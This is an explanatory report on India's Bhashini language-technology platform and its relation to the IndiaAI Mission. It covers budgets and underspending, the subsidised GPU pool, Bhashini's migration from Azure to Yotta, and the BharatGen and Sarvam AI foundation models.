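# Bhashini's place in India's sovereign AI strategy and the IndiaAI Mission

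## What Bhashini and the IndiaAI Mission are, and how they are connected

Bhashini is the Indian government's language technology platform. Its AI models transcribe speech, translate text, read text aloud and extract writing from images, mostly in Indian languages. Government offices, companies and developers use the models through its online service. Prime Minister Narendra Modi launched Bhashini in July 2022. The National Language Translation Mission, a programme of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (the IT ministry), funds it. Some official papers call the programme the National Language Technology Mission.

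The IndiaAI Mission is a separate, later and much larger programme of the same ministry. The Union Cabinet approved it on 7 March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,371.92 crore (about 104 billion rupees) over five years. The mission pays for computing power, datasets, training, startup support and Indian foundation models, which are large models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The official announcement, PMINDIA's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*, gives the aim as "Making AI in India and Making AI Work for India".

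Bhashini is twenty months older than IndiaAI and is not one of its seven parts. They are connected because both bear on sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country controls at one or more levels, and because Indian-language models need both the kind of data that Bhashini collects and the computing that IndiaAI subsidises.

### What Bhashini does

India's constitution lists 22 "scheduled languages", from Hindi and Bengali to Bodo and Santali. A citizen who reads only one of them may find a government website available only in English or Hindi. In response, the Digital India BHASHINI Division (2024), which runs Bhashini, set itself two main tasks: to release language data and models free of charge in all 22 languages, and to run a public platform on which ministries, states, companies and startups can build their own services. The platform handled 10 languages when the Cabinet extended the wider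 Digital India programme in August 2023, and the extension was meant to take it to all 22, according to The Statesman's *Digital India expansion approved; Bhashini to translate 22 languages*.

The main services are these:

- Speech recognition turns a recording into text.
- Machine translation turns text in one language into text in another.
- Speech synthesis, or text-to-speech, turns text into a spoken voice.
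- Text recognition (optical character recognition) turns a scan or photograph of a page into editable text.
- Transliteration rewrites a word in a different script without translating it, which is useful for names and addresses.

Developers can chain these models. For example, a farmer might ask a question in Assamese over the phone when the department that holds the answer works in English. Speech recognition produces Assamese text, translation turns it into English, and the department's system finds an answer. The answer is then translated into Assamese and converted to speech. Errors in one step can carry into the next. If speech recognition gets the name of a crop wrong, even an accurate translation will name the wrong crop.

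Government bodies can use these models without running them themselves. They either connect their websites and apps to Bhashini through an API, which lets one program send requests to another and get results back, or add a ready-made translation plugin to a web page. The Ministry of Education's *AI Language Assamese and Other Languages* (2026), a written answer to parliament, describes both methods in Assam, where Bhashini works with the state government on Assamese, Bengali and other languages. Bhashini also makes finished tools, such as Shrutlekh, which transcribes and translates speech as people talk.

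As of February 2026, the Ministry of Education counted more than 350 models in the collection, built with over 70 partner research institutes. The data used to build them included 246 million parallel sentence pairs and 3.7 million entries of monolingual text. A parallel pair is a sentence and its translation, and a translation model learns from millions of these pairs which wordings correspond. The ministry did not break the total down by language, but languages with little digitised text, such as Bodo and Santali, have far fewer examples than Hindi.

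Much of the research behind Bhashini comes from universities. The best-known contributor is AI4Bharat, a laboratory at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras that has supplied Bhashini with both models and data. Its IndicTrans2 translation models are openly available and cover all 22 scheduled languages. The government also has language projects outside Bhashini. The council that regulates technical education has its own translation tool, Anuvadini, and the Central Institute of Indian Languages has released text and speech collections since 2019.

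### The IndiaAI Mission's seven parts

Bhashini supplies specific language services, while IndiaAI tries to build up a whole national industry. IndiaAI's targets appear in the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026), a parliamentary review of the IT ministry's budget.

| Part | What it supports | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | Cheap access to GPUs, the processors on which most large AI models train and run | 10,000 or more GPUs, plus a "sovereign" cluster of 3,000 |
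| Innovation Centre | Indian foundation models | 15 to 20 models; capacity of over 100 billion parameters, covering major Indian languages |
| Datasets Platform | Public-sector data in a form fit for AI | Data curation units in 50 ministries and departments |
| Application Development Initiative | AI tools for public problems | 25 applied projects |
| FutureSkills | Fellowships and teaching laboratories | 8,000 bachelor's, 5,000 master's and 500 doctoral or postdoctoral students; 570 laboratories |
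| Startup Financing | Risk capital | 1,050 startups |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Tools and guidelines for responsible use | An AI Safety Institute, testing tools and checklists |

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. A model with more than 100 billion of them is expensive to train, and the budget reflects this. Agrawal (2024) reported in *Big chunk of India AI Mission fund to go into AI compute*, citing a ministerial reply, that computing gets ₹4,563.36 crore (44% of the total) and the Innovation Centre gets ₹1,971.37 crore (19%). That leaves about ₹3,837 crore (37%) for everything else. Nearly two thirds of the money is for building models and the computers needed to build and run them.

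Progress against the targets is uneven. By December 2025 the pool of GPUs had reached 38,000, nearly four times the original goal, according to the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office. By August 2026 the government had chosen 20 proposals for foundation models, as the news agency ANI reported in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Twelve are for large multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, and eight are for small language models. These proposals will meet the target for the number of models only if every one of them produces a working model. The supported groups include BharatGen, a consortium led by IIT Bombay, and the Bengaluru startup Sarvam AI. The ANI report also lists 62 prototype applications and 20 in use.

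For 2025-26, the IT ministry set the foundation-model part of the IndiaAI Mission a target of gathering and annotating data in 12 languages, fewer than the 22 in Bhashini's remit.

### Where the two programmes meet

The Digital India Corporation, a not-for-profit company under the IT ministry, houses both IndiaAI and Bhashini. Each has its own "independent business division", and Bhashini's is called the Digital India Bhashini Division. *IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a written answer to parliament from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, describes the arrangement for IndiaAI.

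IndiaAI has its own line in the ministry's budget, whereas the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology lists the language mission under a research scheme called "R&D in IT/Electronics/CCBT". That scheme also covers supercomputing, quantum technology, blockchain, medical electronics and many other areas. The budget table gives only a total for the scheme, so the language mission's funding cannot be compared exactly with IndiaAI's.

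A rough comparison is still possible, because the language mission cannot cost more than the research scheme that contains it. The government budgeted ₹1,248.33 crore for the entire scheme in 2026-27. IndiaAI's five-year outlay averages about ₹2,074 crore a year, so its planned budget is larger than that of the language mission and everything else in the scheme combined. But in 2024-25, the scheme actually spent ₹1,175.51 crore, while IndiaAI spent ₹19.24 crore. The language mission would have needed less than 2% of the scheme's spending to outspend IndiaAI that year.

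The most concrete link between the two is AIKosh, the IndiaAI Mission's public catalogue of datasets and models. Officials were still planning the datasets platform in December 2024. By February 2026, Bhashini's datasets and models were available through AIKosh as well as Bhashini's own platform, so a startup that trains a model on IndiaAI's subsidised GPUs can also find Bhashini's translation data in IndiaAI's catalogue.

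A listing makes data available but doesn't show that anyone has trained a model on it. If sentences average 20 words, which is a rough guess, 246 million sentence pairs contain about 10 billion words, counting both sides. Large models today train on trillions, so Bhashini's data would be a small share of a foundation model's training data. It is valuable mainly for its matched translations and its coverage of languages that have little text on the open web.

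### Slow spending and the committee's criticism

India's government sets a budget at the start of each financial year, which runs from April to March, and revises it during the year based on spending so far. The revisions to IndiaAI's budget have been steep.

| Financial year | Ministry's request (₹ crore) | Original budget (₹ crore) | Revised budget (₹ crore) | Spent (₹ crore) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
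| 2024-25 | 551.75 | 551.75 | 173.00 | 19.24 |
| 2025-26 | 2,000.00 | 2,000.00 | 800.00 | 256.86 (to 31 December 2025) |
| 2026-27 | 2,000.00 | 1,000.00 | – | – |

By the end of 2025, 21 months after the start of its first financial year, IndiaAI had spent ₹276.10 crore, or 2.7% of its five-year outlay. Even if the ministry spends the programme's full revised budget for 2025-26 and full budget for 2026-27, total spending after three years will be about 17.5% of the outlay.

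The IT ministry told parliament that it had spent the first phase setting up institutions, consulting and writing guidelines, and that work had since sped up. In its March 2026 report, the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology noted that the ministry had spent only 32% of the revised budget by December and had obtained only half of what it requested for 2026-27. The committee asked why spending was low. It also recorded "concerns about the development of a sovereign AI model", without explaining them, and listed expensive hardware, supply delays and data centres' power and water use as significant problems. At a hearing in February, members had also asked why the purchase of the promised 10,000 GPUs was late.

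That last question seems at odds with the official count of 38,000 GPUs. This is probably because most of them belong to private cloud companies, and the mission makes them available at subsidised rates. The official count can therefore rise well before the government spends much money, and long before it owns a large cluster.

Other new technology programmes in India have also started slowly. Menon (2026), in *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis*, found that the government's semiconductor scheme used 9% of its budget in 2024-25. The Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) reports that the 2025-26 budget for another department's research and innovation fund was revised from ₹20,000 crore down to ₹3,000 crore. IndiaAI's underspending is therefore not unusual and does not prove that the mission has achieved little, but it makes the headline figure of ₹10,371.92 crore a poor measure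 of the support Indian model builders have received so far. When the committee asked which schemes had priority for 2026-27, the ministry named five, including the research scheme that funds Bhashini, and IndiaAI was not among them.

### IndiaAI Mission 2.0

The ministry began to talk of a second mission before it had spent much of the first one's money. In 2025, Outlook Business' *How India’s ₹20,000 Crore AI Mission Could Be a Game Changer* reported plans to nearly double the outlay to about ₹20,000 crore, citing unnamed sources. On 30 January 2026, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the plan, telling reporters that the first phase would end in "another five to six months" and that Mission 2.0 would follow with significantly more money. *Centre to roll out India AI Mission 2.0 with bigger funding* (Athrady, 2026) gives no amount, and consultations had not yet begun.

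In February, around the time of an international AI summit in New Delhi, the minister said the new mission would concentrate on research and development and announced 20,000 more GPUs for the shared pool, according to Bizz Buzz's *AI Mission 2.0 to launch soon* (2026). telecomlive's *Union Minster Ashwini Vaishnaw outlines IndiaAI Mission 2.0* (2026) lists wider adoption of AI across the economy and tools for small businesses as further aims.

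The minister's timeframe for Mission 2.0 ended in July 2026, but in August the government was still reporting its approved models and computing projects under the original IndiaAI Mission. It is therefore safest to treat Mission 2.0 as an announced plan with no confirmed budget or start date. The plan changes little for Bhashini so far, because none of the announced priorities would move it into IndiaAI or change how the government funds it.

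### Four levels of sovereignty

Indian officials often describe AI as a "stack" of layers. The Press Information Bureau names five: applications, models, compute, infrastructure and energy. This list leaves out data, which is where Bhashini contributes most. Data, hosting, models and chips are more useful levels for judging how much control India has over a given system.

Control over data means that a country can collect, keep and reuse the text and speech used to train models, without a foreign company's permission. Bhashini gives India much of this control. But because Bhashini publishes its datasets, foreign labs can also train on them, which may make their models better at Indian languages.

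Hosting covers the computers a system runs on and the company that operates them. A server in Mumbai is under Indian jurisdiction, but if an American firm operates it, that firm may also have to obey American law and can change its terms or withdraw its service. Location and ownership therefore need separate checks. Bhashini's move to Indian-run data centres matters at the level of hosting.

India has the most control over an AI model when the model was trained in India by people who have the data, code and skills to do it again. Holding a copy of someone else's model gives a weaker form of control. Developers in India can download and adapt an open model from abroad, and nobody can switch off their copy, but they depend on the original maker for the next version. They have neither form of control over a model that is available only through a foreign company's API.

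Sovereignty is hardest to achieve in chips. The GPUs in India's shared pool are foreign designs, so even a model trained by Indian engineers on Indian data in an Indian data centre depends on imported processors, other countries' export rules and a supply chain India does not control. The government is finalising a roadmap for an Indian GPU, according to Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw*.

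## Bhashini's move to Indian-run data centres

Bhashini has moved from Microsoft's Azure cloud to Yotta Data Services, an Indian cloud company. The move gave India more control over where the platform runs and who runs it, but Bhashini still depends on American chips.

### From Azure to Yotta

Bhashini ran more than 300 language models on Azure, using a machine-learning service, managed databases and rented machines with GPUs, according to Microsoft's undated customer profile, *Overcoming the language barrier*. In December 2024 Bhashini's chief executive, Amitabh Nag, said the platform handled about six million inferences a day, each a single run of a model, such as translating a sentence or reading it aloud. This took about 150 GPUs, and 300 to 500 at busy times, according to Business Today's *Bhashini CEO Amitabh Nag highlights AI platform's role in bridging language gaps* (2024).

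Nag said the move gave Bhashini more control, resilience and room to grow. The IT ministry stressed that datasets, models and citizens' exchanges with the platform would stay within India's jurisdiction, according to News On AIR's *Yotta Data Services deploys BHASHINI's end-to-end sovereign AI cloud on Government platforms* (2026). Neither cited an outage, a security breach or a dispute with Microsoft, so policy was probably the reason.

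Yotta (2026) announced the completed move on 9 February 2026, at an event it hosted with Bhashini's division a week before the AI summit in New Delhi. Its engineers had transferred more than 3.5 billion files, averaging about 63 kilobytes each and totalling over 200 tebibytes (about 220 terabytes), in two to three months. Copying that much data in three months takes under 30 megabytes a second, which a good home broadband line could carry. The number of files was probably the harder part, since the engineers had to transfer about 450 a second to finish in that time.

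The transfer also covered the models, databases, APIs and the software that coordinates them. In Telecom Live's *Bhashini migrates to Yotta's sovereign AI cloud*, Yotta's chief executive, Sunil Gupta, says the company had to re-engineer several layers of the system. This is plausible, because leaving Azure means replacing Azure's own machine-learning and database services. Bhashini now uses Yotta's Government Community Cloud and its Shakti Cloud, which provides the GPUs.

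### The Maha Kumbh festival

Yotta cites the Maha Kumbh, a Hindu festival held in Prayagraj from 13 January to 26 February 2025, as evidence that the new system works at scale. Organisers expected about 400 million visitors. Yotta said that Shakti Cloud powered Bhashini's translation and voice services there. Yotta's *Sovereign AI Cloud Transformation Report*, launched with Bhashini at the February event, draws on this deployment.

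MeitY's *Multilingual Accessibility During Mahakumbh* (2025), a reply to parliament, describes the services. Police used Bhashini on an emergency helpline and through an app built for more than 50,000 officers. A lost-and-found system turned spoken reports into announcements in over 20 languages. A chatbot, Kumbh Sah'AI'yak, answered visitors' questions in 11 languages.

The same reply gives total use as more than 1.5 million transactions, including 350,000 transliterations, 300,000 pieces of synthesised speech and 200,000 text translations. Over the festival's 45 days, that averages about 33,000 a day, or roughly 0.6% of the six million daily inferences that Nag had reported a month earlier. Even if all 1.5 million had come on one day, they would have equalled only a quarter of Bhashini's normal daily load. A transaction may involve more than one inference, but the festival still tested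 Bhashini's usefulness in a crowded, multilingual place more than its computing capacity. Better evidence of capacity came in March 2026, when the platform was processing over 15 million inferences a day, according to News On AIR's *BHASHa INterface for India- BHASHINI enables availability of advanced AI models* (2026).

The chatbot also relied more on foreign technology than the announcement suggests. It used Llama, the American company Meta's open model family, while Bhashini translated questions and answers, according to PIB's *BHASHINI* (2025), a government explainer. The Week's *Multi-lingual AI chatbot to assist visitors during Maha Kumbh Mela 2025* (2024) reported that Krutrim, an Indian AI company, provided the open-source language model. Both accounts could be true if Krutrim hosted Llama, Bhashini translated and Yotta ran Bhashini's part.

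### Evidence on cost, reliability and security

Yotta, the supplier, reported up to 40% better performance, 20 to 30% lower costs, 99.99% uptime and no data loss. The officials who endorsed the project were Yotta's customers. Digital India's *Yotta and BHASHINI Collaborate to Enable Sovereign AI Cloud*, on a government website, repeats the opening of Yotta's press release almost word for word. Shaastra's *More for less* (2026), an article in IIT Madras's science magazine, repeated the cost saving five months later, with Gupta as its source. Microsoft's profile is independent of Yotta, but it only confirms that Bhashini used Azure.

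The performance figure is hard to interpret because "performance" could mean faster replies, more requests handled at once or something else. Yotta also installed clusters of Nvidia H100 GPUs while rewriting the software for speech and language models. Some of the improvement might have been possible on Azure with the same chips and software changes.

An uptime of 99.99% allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year, but Yotta did not state the period it measured. The company lists several security certifications, including SOC 2, for which outside auditors examine a firm's controls. These certifications apply to Yotta's services in general and are not a test of Bhashini's installation. Audited bills from before and after the move, a public record of outages and an outside security test would be much stronger evidence.

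### What India now controls

The move changed hosting more than the other three levels of sovereignty. An Indian company now operates the platform from India, so Microsoft can no longer change its terms or withdraw the service. Yotta did not say where Azure had stored Bhashini's data. If it was already in Indian data centres, the move changed the operator but not the country where the data is stored.

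The move gave India only limited additional control over data. Indian hosting can protect unpublished material, especially what citizens type and say when they use a public service, but it does not restrict the datasets that Bhashini publishes. The move also did not change who had trained Bhashini's models, so India's control over model training stayed the same.

Bhashini still relies on Nvidia, an American company, for its chips. Yotta also uses Nvidia's software to deploy and run AI models, according to an Nvidia customer profile. The chips Yotta already owns will keep working if relations with the United States worsen, but replacing or adding to them could become difficult. The IT ministry acknowledges the problem, noting on the Digital India website that GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country", which it does not name.

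This dependence is growing. In August 2026 Yotta planned to order 50,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs and 45,000 of its GB300s, according to Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026). The combined order would be two and a half times the size of the IndiaAI Mission's shared pool. Indian alternatives are at an early stage. Shaastra found that Indian AI hardware mostly suits smaller models and devices, such as cars, that run AI locally. SandLogic, one of the companies it profiled, had not yet finalised its main chip for manufacture.

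In March 2026, a month after announcing the move to a single supplier, the government described Bhashini's cloud as "fully vendor- and cloud-agnostic". That description is consistent with the move if it means that Bhashini could change suppliers again. Yotta said that it had built the new system from open-source components that run on any cloud, and another host could run those without Azure's or Yotta's permission. That would make a second move cheaper than the first, but Bhashini would still depend on Yotta until it moved. If Yotta failed, Bhashini would need a working copy elsewhere or weeks to build one, and the government has not described any such backup. The "vendor-agnostic" claim is least convincing for chips, since engineers would probably have to adapt and retest software tuned for the H100 before it ran well on another company's processors.

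Yotta works with American cloud companies. In February 2026 it agreed to install Amazon's cloud equipment for the National Informatics Centre, which runs the government's own cloud, according to Amazon's *AWS and Yotta Data Services Collaborate to Deploy Hybrid Cloud Infrastructure*. That project is separate from Bhashini, but it shows that an Indian contractor can still bring in foreign technology.

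### How the shared GPU pool works

Yotta is also one of the largest suppliers to the IndiaAI Mission's shared GPU pool, which works in four steps:

1. **Bidding.** The government invites companies to offer GPUs of particular types at an hourly price. The lowest bid for each type, known as the L1 price, sets the rate.
2. **Installation.** Approved companies buy the chips, install them in their data centres and connect them to the mission's online portal.
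3. **Application.** Startups, researchers and government bodies apply through the portal, which opened on 6 March 2025, according to Northeast Herald's *Ashwini Vaishnaw launches AI Compute Portal*. The government approves a number of GPU hours for each project. One GPU hour is one GPU running for one hour.
4. **Payment.** The user pays part of the hourly price and the government pays the rest.

After three rounds of bidding, the average L1 (lowest-bid) price was nearly ₹115 per GPU hour, and the price for an H100 was about ₹140, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). Users pay about ₹65 an hour, nearly a third of the global average cost according to PIB's *Democratising AI in India* (2026). If both averages cover a similar mix of chips, the government pays the other ₹50 or so, about 43% of the price. A startup that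 used 100 GPUs for a day would then pay ₹1.56 lakh (₹156,000), and the government would add ₹1.2 lakh.

Besides its 38,000 or more GPUs, the pool has 1,050 TPUs, Google's AI chips. The official count covers chips that companies have agreed to supply, and installation can lag well behind. In June 2025, the government had approved 34,333 GPUs, but suppliers had installed only about 17,300, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*. By August 2026, the government had also ordered a large AI system of its own for a National Informatics Centre data centre in Delhi, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*.

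### Whether Bhashini uses the pool

Bhashini probably gets its GPUs through the pool, which government bodies can apply to, and pays for its other cloud services separately. Yotta and the ministry did not explain the payment arrangements when they announced the move. In early May 2025, while Yotta was installing its share of the pool, the company received 200 H100s for Bhashini and 4,096 for the startup Sarvam AI. These chips arrived more than two months after the Maha Kumbh ended, so the festival's services must have run on other machines.

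Storage, databases and ordinary servers would need a different arrangement. In February 2025 the Digital India Corporation issued *Empanelment of Managed Service Provider (MSP) and Cloud Service Provider (CSP)* (2025), a notice seeking companies to provide general cloud services for five years. The corporation houses Bhashini, so Bhashini could get these services through such a company, but the notice does not show that Yotta won a contract or that Bhashini used one.

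If IndiaAI subsidises Bhashini's GPUs, part of the claimed 20 to 30% saving may be a cost moved from the language mission's budget to IndiaAI's. The sums are small either way, since running 200 H100s all year at ₹140 per GPU-hour would cost about ₹24.5 crore before any subsidy, or 0.24% of IndiaAI's five-year outlay.

### How much of the pool is in use

In July 2026 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told parliament that it had sanctioned 9.318 million GPU hours for 237 projects. That is 2.8% of the roughly 333 million hours that 38,000 GPUs would provide if they ran all year (38,000 × 24 × 365).

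Demand from the 237 projects is clearly small compared with the size of the pool, but the pool's true rate of use is unknown. The ministry's figure of 9.318 million hours does not show that 97% of the pool is idle, because it counts hours approved, which may differ from hours used, and does not specify a single year. It also seems to leave out some of the largest users. Sarvam's 4,096 GPUs alone would use that many hours in 95 days. If they ran all year on top of the sanctioned hours, the total would be about 45 million hours, or 14% of capacity. The percentage would be higher still if other model builders were included or fewer GPUs were installed.

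Officials have also said that demand is too low. In October 2026 one told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The government was therefore likely to encourage suppliers to sell computing to customers anywhere in the world, at commercial prices above the L1 rates. Suppliers had asked for this to stay profitable until Indian demand grew. The chips would remain in India, but foreign firms could use machines installed for a programme meant to build Indian AI.

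Two weeks later, Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reported that Indian AI builders were struggling to get the chips, memory and power they needed. Both reports could be right, because a company that needs thousands of the newest GPUs in one cluster gets little help from spare older ones spread across several suppliers. Slow approvals could also leave chips idle while startups wait.

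For the next 10,000 GPUs, the government plans to buy five years of computing time from the suppliers and pass it on to users as they apply. This would reserve capacity for Indian users, but the government would bear the cost if few of them applied. Five years of continuous use would total 438 million GPU hours. At the average price of ₹115 an hour, that would cost about ₹5,040 crore before any user payments, more than IndiaAI's entire computing budget. Even at ₹57 an hour, the L1 price for Intel's older Gaudi 2 chip, it would cost about ₹2,500 crore.

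The new terms also strengthen a criticism in Sahdev's *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026). Sahdev argues that computing gets cheaper without public help and that GPUs lose their value within a few years, and would rather spend the money on data, where India's many languages give it an advantage. Under the original terms, suppliers owned the chips and carried most of the risk that they would become outdated. A government that commits to five years of computing time takes on much of that risk.

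## BharatGen and Sarvam AI: Indian-language models with public support

Most of the IndiaAI Mission's computing subsidy goes to teams building foundation models. BharatGen, a consortium of public institutes, received the largest award, and Sarvam AI, a private startup, is the best-known recipient. Both make speech models for the same tasks as Bhashini's, and since March 2026 Bhashini has offered some of Sarvam's models alongside its own.

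### How the mission chooses model builders

The mission began inviting proposals on 30 January 2025 and had received 506 by the end of April, according to IndiaAI. An expert panel judged them on team ability, technical plan, timetable, intended uses and financial prospects. Successful applicants receive grants or computing credits as they reach agreed milestones.

The government announced Sarvam as the first winner in April 2025, followed by three other startups, Soket AI, Gnani.ai and Gan.ai. It added eight more teams in September, including BharatGen, bringing the total to 12. By July 2026 it had chosen 20 proposals, about 4% of the 506 received if all 20 came from the original call.

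The mission could not have supported every ambitious proposal. In *From Proposals to Products*, Sachdeva counted 43 proposals for large language models that would each need at least 2,000 GPUs. Together they would need at least 86,000, more than twice the shared pool. Sachdeva also suspects that the process favours established companies and universities, but the government has not published the data on applicants that would show whether it does.

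Builders keep the rights to their models and can sell access to them. The government can also use the models freely "for public good", an IT ministry official said in Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission*.

### The subsidy rate and the state's stake in Sarvam

Published accounts give three different subsidy rates: 40%, 100% and 25%.

In early 2025 the government offered a general subsidy of up to 40% of eligible users' computing costs, according to its National e-Governance Division (NeGD, 2025). Teams that train foundation models may get more. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* cites an unnamed source who said that the government pays all of these teams' computing costs and applies the 40% rate only to other work, such as running finished models. PIB's *India AI Stack* (2026), a government explainer,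 instead describes support for up to 25% of startups' computing costs through a mix of grants and equity.

Government support for Sarvam covers either 40% or all of its project cost, depending on what counts as support. Outlook Business reported a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore on a project cost of ₹246.71 crore, which is 40%. But PIB's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026) puts the company's "financial and compute support" at ₹246.72 crore, the whole cost. Both figures could be right if the government gave Sarvam 40% outright and provided the other 60% in return for a stake in the company.

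The reported size of the government's stake is consistent with this. In June 2026 the government expected to own 1–2% of Sarvam, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission*. Sarvam had given it compulsorily convertible debentures, a form of debt that must later turn into shares, in return for subsidised computing. Investors valued Sarvam at about $1.5 billion, so the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million. At roughly ₹90 to the dollar, both 60% of the project cost (about $16 million) and the full cost (about $27 million) fall within that range. The figures therefore support the idea of an equity deal but do not prove the 60% split.

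Most likely, then, 40% is the ordinary rate and foundation-model builders can get up to 100%, partly in exchange for shares. The 25% figure fits neither account of Sarvam's award, and PIB did not explain it. A stake of 1–2% would give the state a small share of any gains but almost no control over the company.

### Money committed and money spent

Most announcements give the amount the government has agreed to provide, which is much more than it has paid. In September 2025, the IT ministry allocated ₹1,500 crore to the eight new teams, according to Business Today (2025). By the end of that year, the entire IndiaAI Mission had spent ₹276.10 crore.

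Some accounts confuse money the government has promised with money it has paid. The Takshashila Institution described more than ₹1,100 crore of computing subsidy as "disbursed". But even if the mission had spent its whole revised budget for 2025-26, its total spending by March 2026 would have been only about ₹819 crore, so the higher figure must include money not yet paid.

The news site ThePrint later counted commitments up to 8 October 2026. It found that foundation-model builders received ₹1,058 crore of the ₹1,275 crore committed, or 83%, while researchers, students and fellows received 0.8%. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan cite this count in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* and argue that subsidising a few champions will not create an industry. Some imbalance is inevitable, because training a large model costs far more than a typical research project. But officials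 say that demand for the computing pool is too low, so the mission could probably give researchers much more computing time without taking any from the model builders.

### BharatGen's funding and models

BharatGen began outside the IndiaAI Mission. The Department of Science and Technology launched it in September 2024 and provided ₹235 crore through a technology hub at IIT Bombay. The department's *Launch of BharatGen* describes a two-year project with seven institutions. IIT Kharagpur and IIIT Delhi have since joined, bringing the total to nine.

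The IndiaAI award in September 2025 was about four times as large. The Tribune reported it as ₹988.6 crore, which Business Today rounded to ₹989 crore. The Department of Science and Technology's *Dr. Jitendra Singh hails "BharatGen" as India's first sovereign multilingual and multimodal* gives ₹1,058 crore, the same as ThePrint's total for all model builders' computing. The lower figure is more credible because it comes from the announcement of the award, and the higher one would leave nothing for Sarvam and the others in ThePrint's count. Together with Sarvam's ₹98.68 crore, even the lower figure slightly exceeds ThePrint's total, so some of BharatGen's money is probably for data and staff rather than computing.

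BharatGen's first text model, Param-1, has 2.9 billion parameters and works in two languages. The consortium trained it on 7.5 trillion tokens, the short pieces a model splits text into. More than a third of this material, or at least 2.5 trillion tokens, was Indian. Bhashini's sentence pairs contain perhaps 10 billion words. Even at four tokens a word, they would make up less than 2% of that Indian material.

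In February 2026, BharatGen launched Param2, a 17-billion-parameter model that supports all 22 scheduled languages. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token and so needs less computation than its size suggests. That month the science minister told parliament that BharatGen's speech and vision models covered 15 languages, according to *BharatGen AI To Complete Text Models In 22 Indian Languages This Month* (Kanchwala, 2026). These counts don't measure how well the models work in each language. BharatGen's IndiaAI award is also meant to support models with up to a trillion parameters, nearly 60 times the size of Param2.

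### Where BharatGen overlaps with Bhashini

BharatGen's smaller models do several of the same jobs as Bhashini's. Shrutam recognises speech, and Sooktam reads text aloud in nine Indian languages. Patram reads documents, as Bhashini's text recognition does, but can also answer questions about them. BharatGen used its models to build a prototype called Krishi Sathi, which lets farmers ask for advice by voice on WhatsApp, the kind of service Bhashini is meant to make possible.

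Some duplication is useful because government departments can compare rival models and choose the better one. Shrutam, with only 30 million parameters, may also suit cheap devices that cannot run a larger model. Paying twice to record and transcribe the same languages is harder to justify, since any number of teams can reuse one dataset. BharatGen runs its own data collection programme, Bharat Data Sagar.

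It is unclear whether BharatGen and Bhashini have a formal agreement to share data or models. The Department of Science and Technology lists IBM, the software company Zoho, several ministries and the state of Maharashtra among BharatGen's partners, but not Bhashini. BharatGen would not need an agreement to use the datasets that Bhashini publishes through AIKosh. The two also share an institution, IIT Madras, which is home to AI4Bharat and belongs to the BharatGen consortium.

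### Sarvam AI and the dispute over Sarvam-M

Pratyush Kumar co-founded the AI4Bharat laboratory before he started Sarvam with Vivek Raghavan, and both helped write the paper that introduced AI4Bharat's IndicTrans2 translation models. Some of the expertise behind Bhashini's translation work therefore also went into Sarvam.

The government chose Sarvam to build an open model with 120 billion parameters. The project cost of ₹246.71 crore would pay for Sarvam's 4,096 H100 GPUs for about six months at about ₹140 per GPU hour. Kumar said the subsidy went to the GPU providers, not to Sarvam, according to Rediff's *Sarvam AI Co-Founder Counters Social Media Scrutiny On Token Factory* (2026).

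In May 2025, soon after its selection, Sarvam released Sarvam-M, a smaller model with 24 billion parameters. Sarvam built it by further training Mistral Small, an open model from the French company Mistral. Critics asked why India's chosen builder of a sovereign model had started from a foreign one, and pointed to the small number of early downloads. Defenders replied that adapting an open model is a normal and much cheaper way to improve its performance in Indian languages.

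As critics said, Sarvam-M gave India only a weaker form of control, because Sarvam had not trained the underlying model. The government had selected the company to build a different model, and that work led to two models that Sarvam trained itself, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Sarvam presented them in February 2026 and released them openly in March. Both support 22 Indian languages. The larger one meets the IndiaAI Mission's goal of a model with more than 100 billion parameters, though it is smaller than Sarvam originally planned.

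### Sarvam's models on Bhashini

On 12 March 2026, News On AIR reported that Bhashini had begun offering Sarvam's open models but did not name them. Sarvam had released its 30- and 105-billion-parameter models six days earlier, so those are the most likely candidates.

If so, this was an important change, because Bhashini's own models mainly convert language and leave the answering to other models, such as Meta's Llama in the Maha Kumbh chatbot. With Sarvam's models, a department could get both the language services and the answers from Indian-trained models on one platform. The arrangement would also connect the two government programmes more directly than a shared catalogue does, because Bhashini would distribute a model that IndiaAI had helped pay for.

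Sarvam is also a potential competitor to Bhashini, because government bodies can buy similar services directly from it. Its speech recognition model, Saaras, covers all 22 scheduled languages, works with low-quality telephone audio and can handle speakers who mix languages. Its speech synthesis model, Bulbul, supports 11 languages. The agency that runs Aadhaar, India's national identity system, has chosen Sarvam to provide voice services in 10 languages on the agency's own computers.

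### The Token Factory dispute

Sarvam launched Token Factory in November 2026 to sell access to AI models running on GPUs in India. Customers can choose Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model, Google's Gemma or several Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Kimi, according to Business Standard's *Explained* (2026). Sarvam's sale of access to the Chinese models drew an online backlash because the company had been a leading advocate of Indian AI independence, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026).

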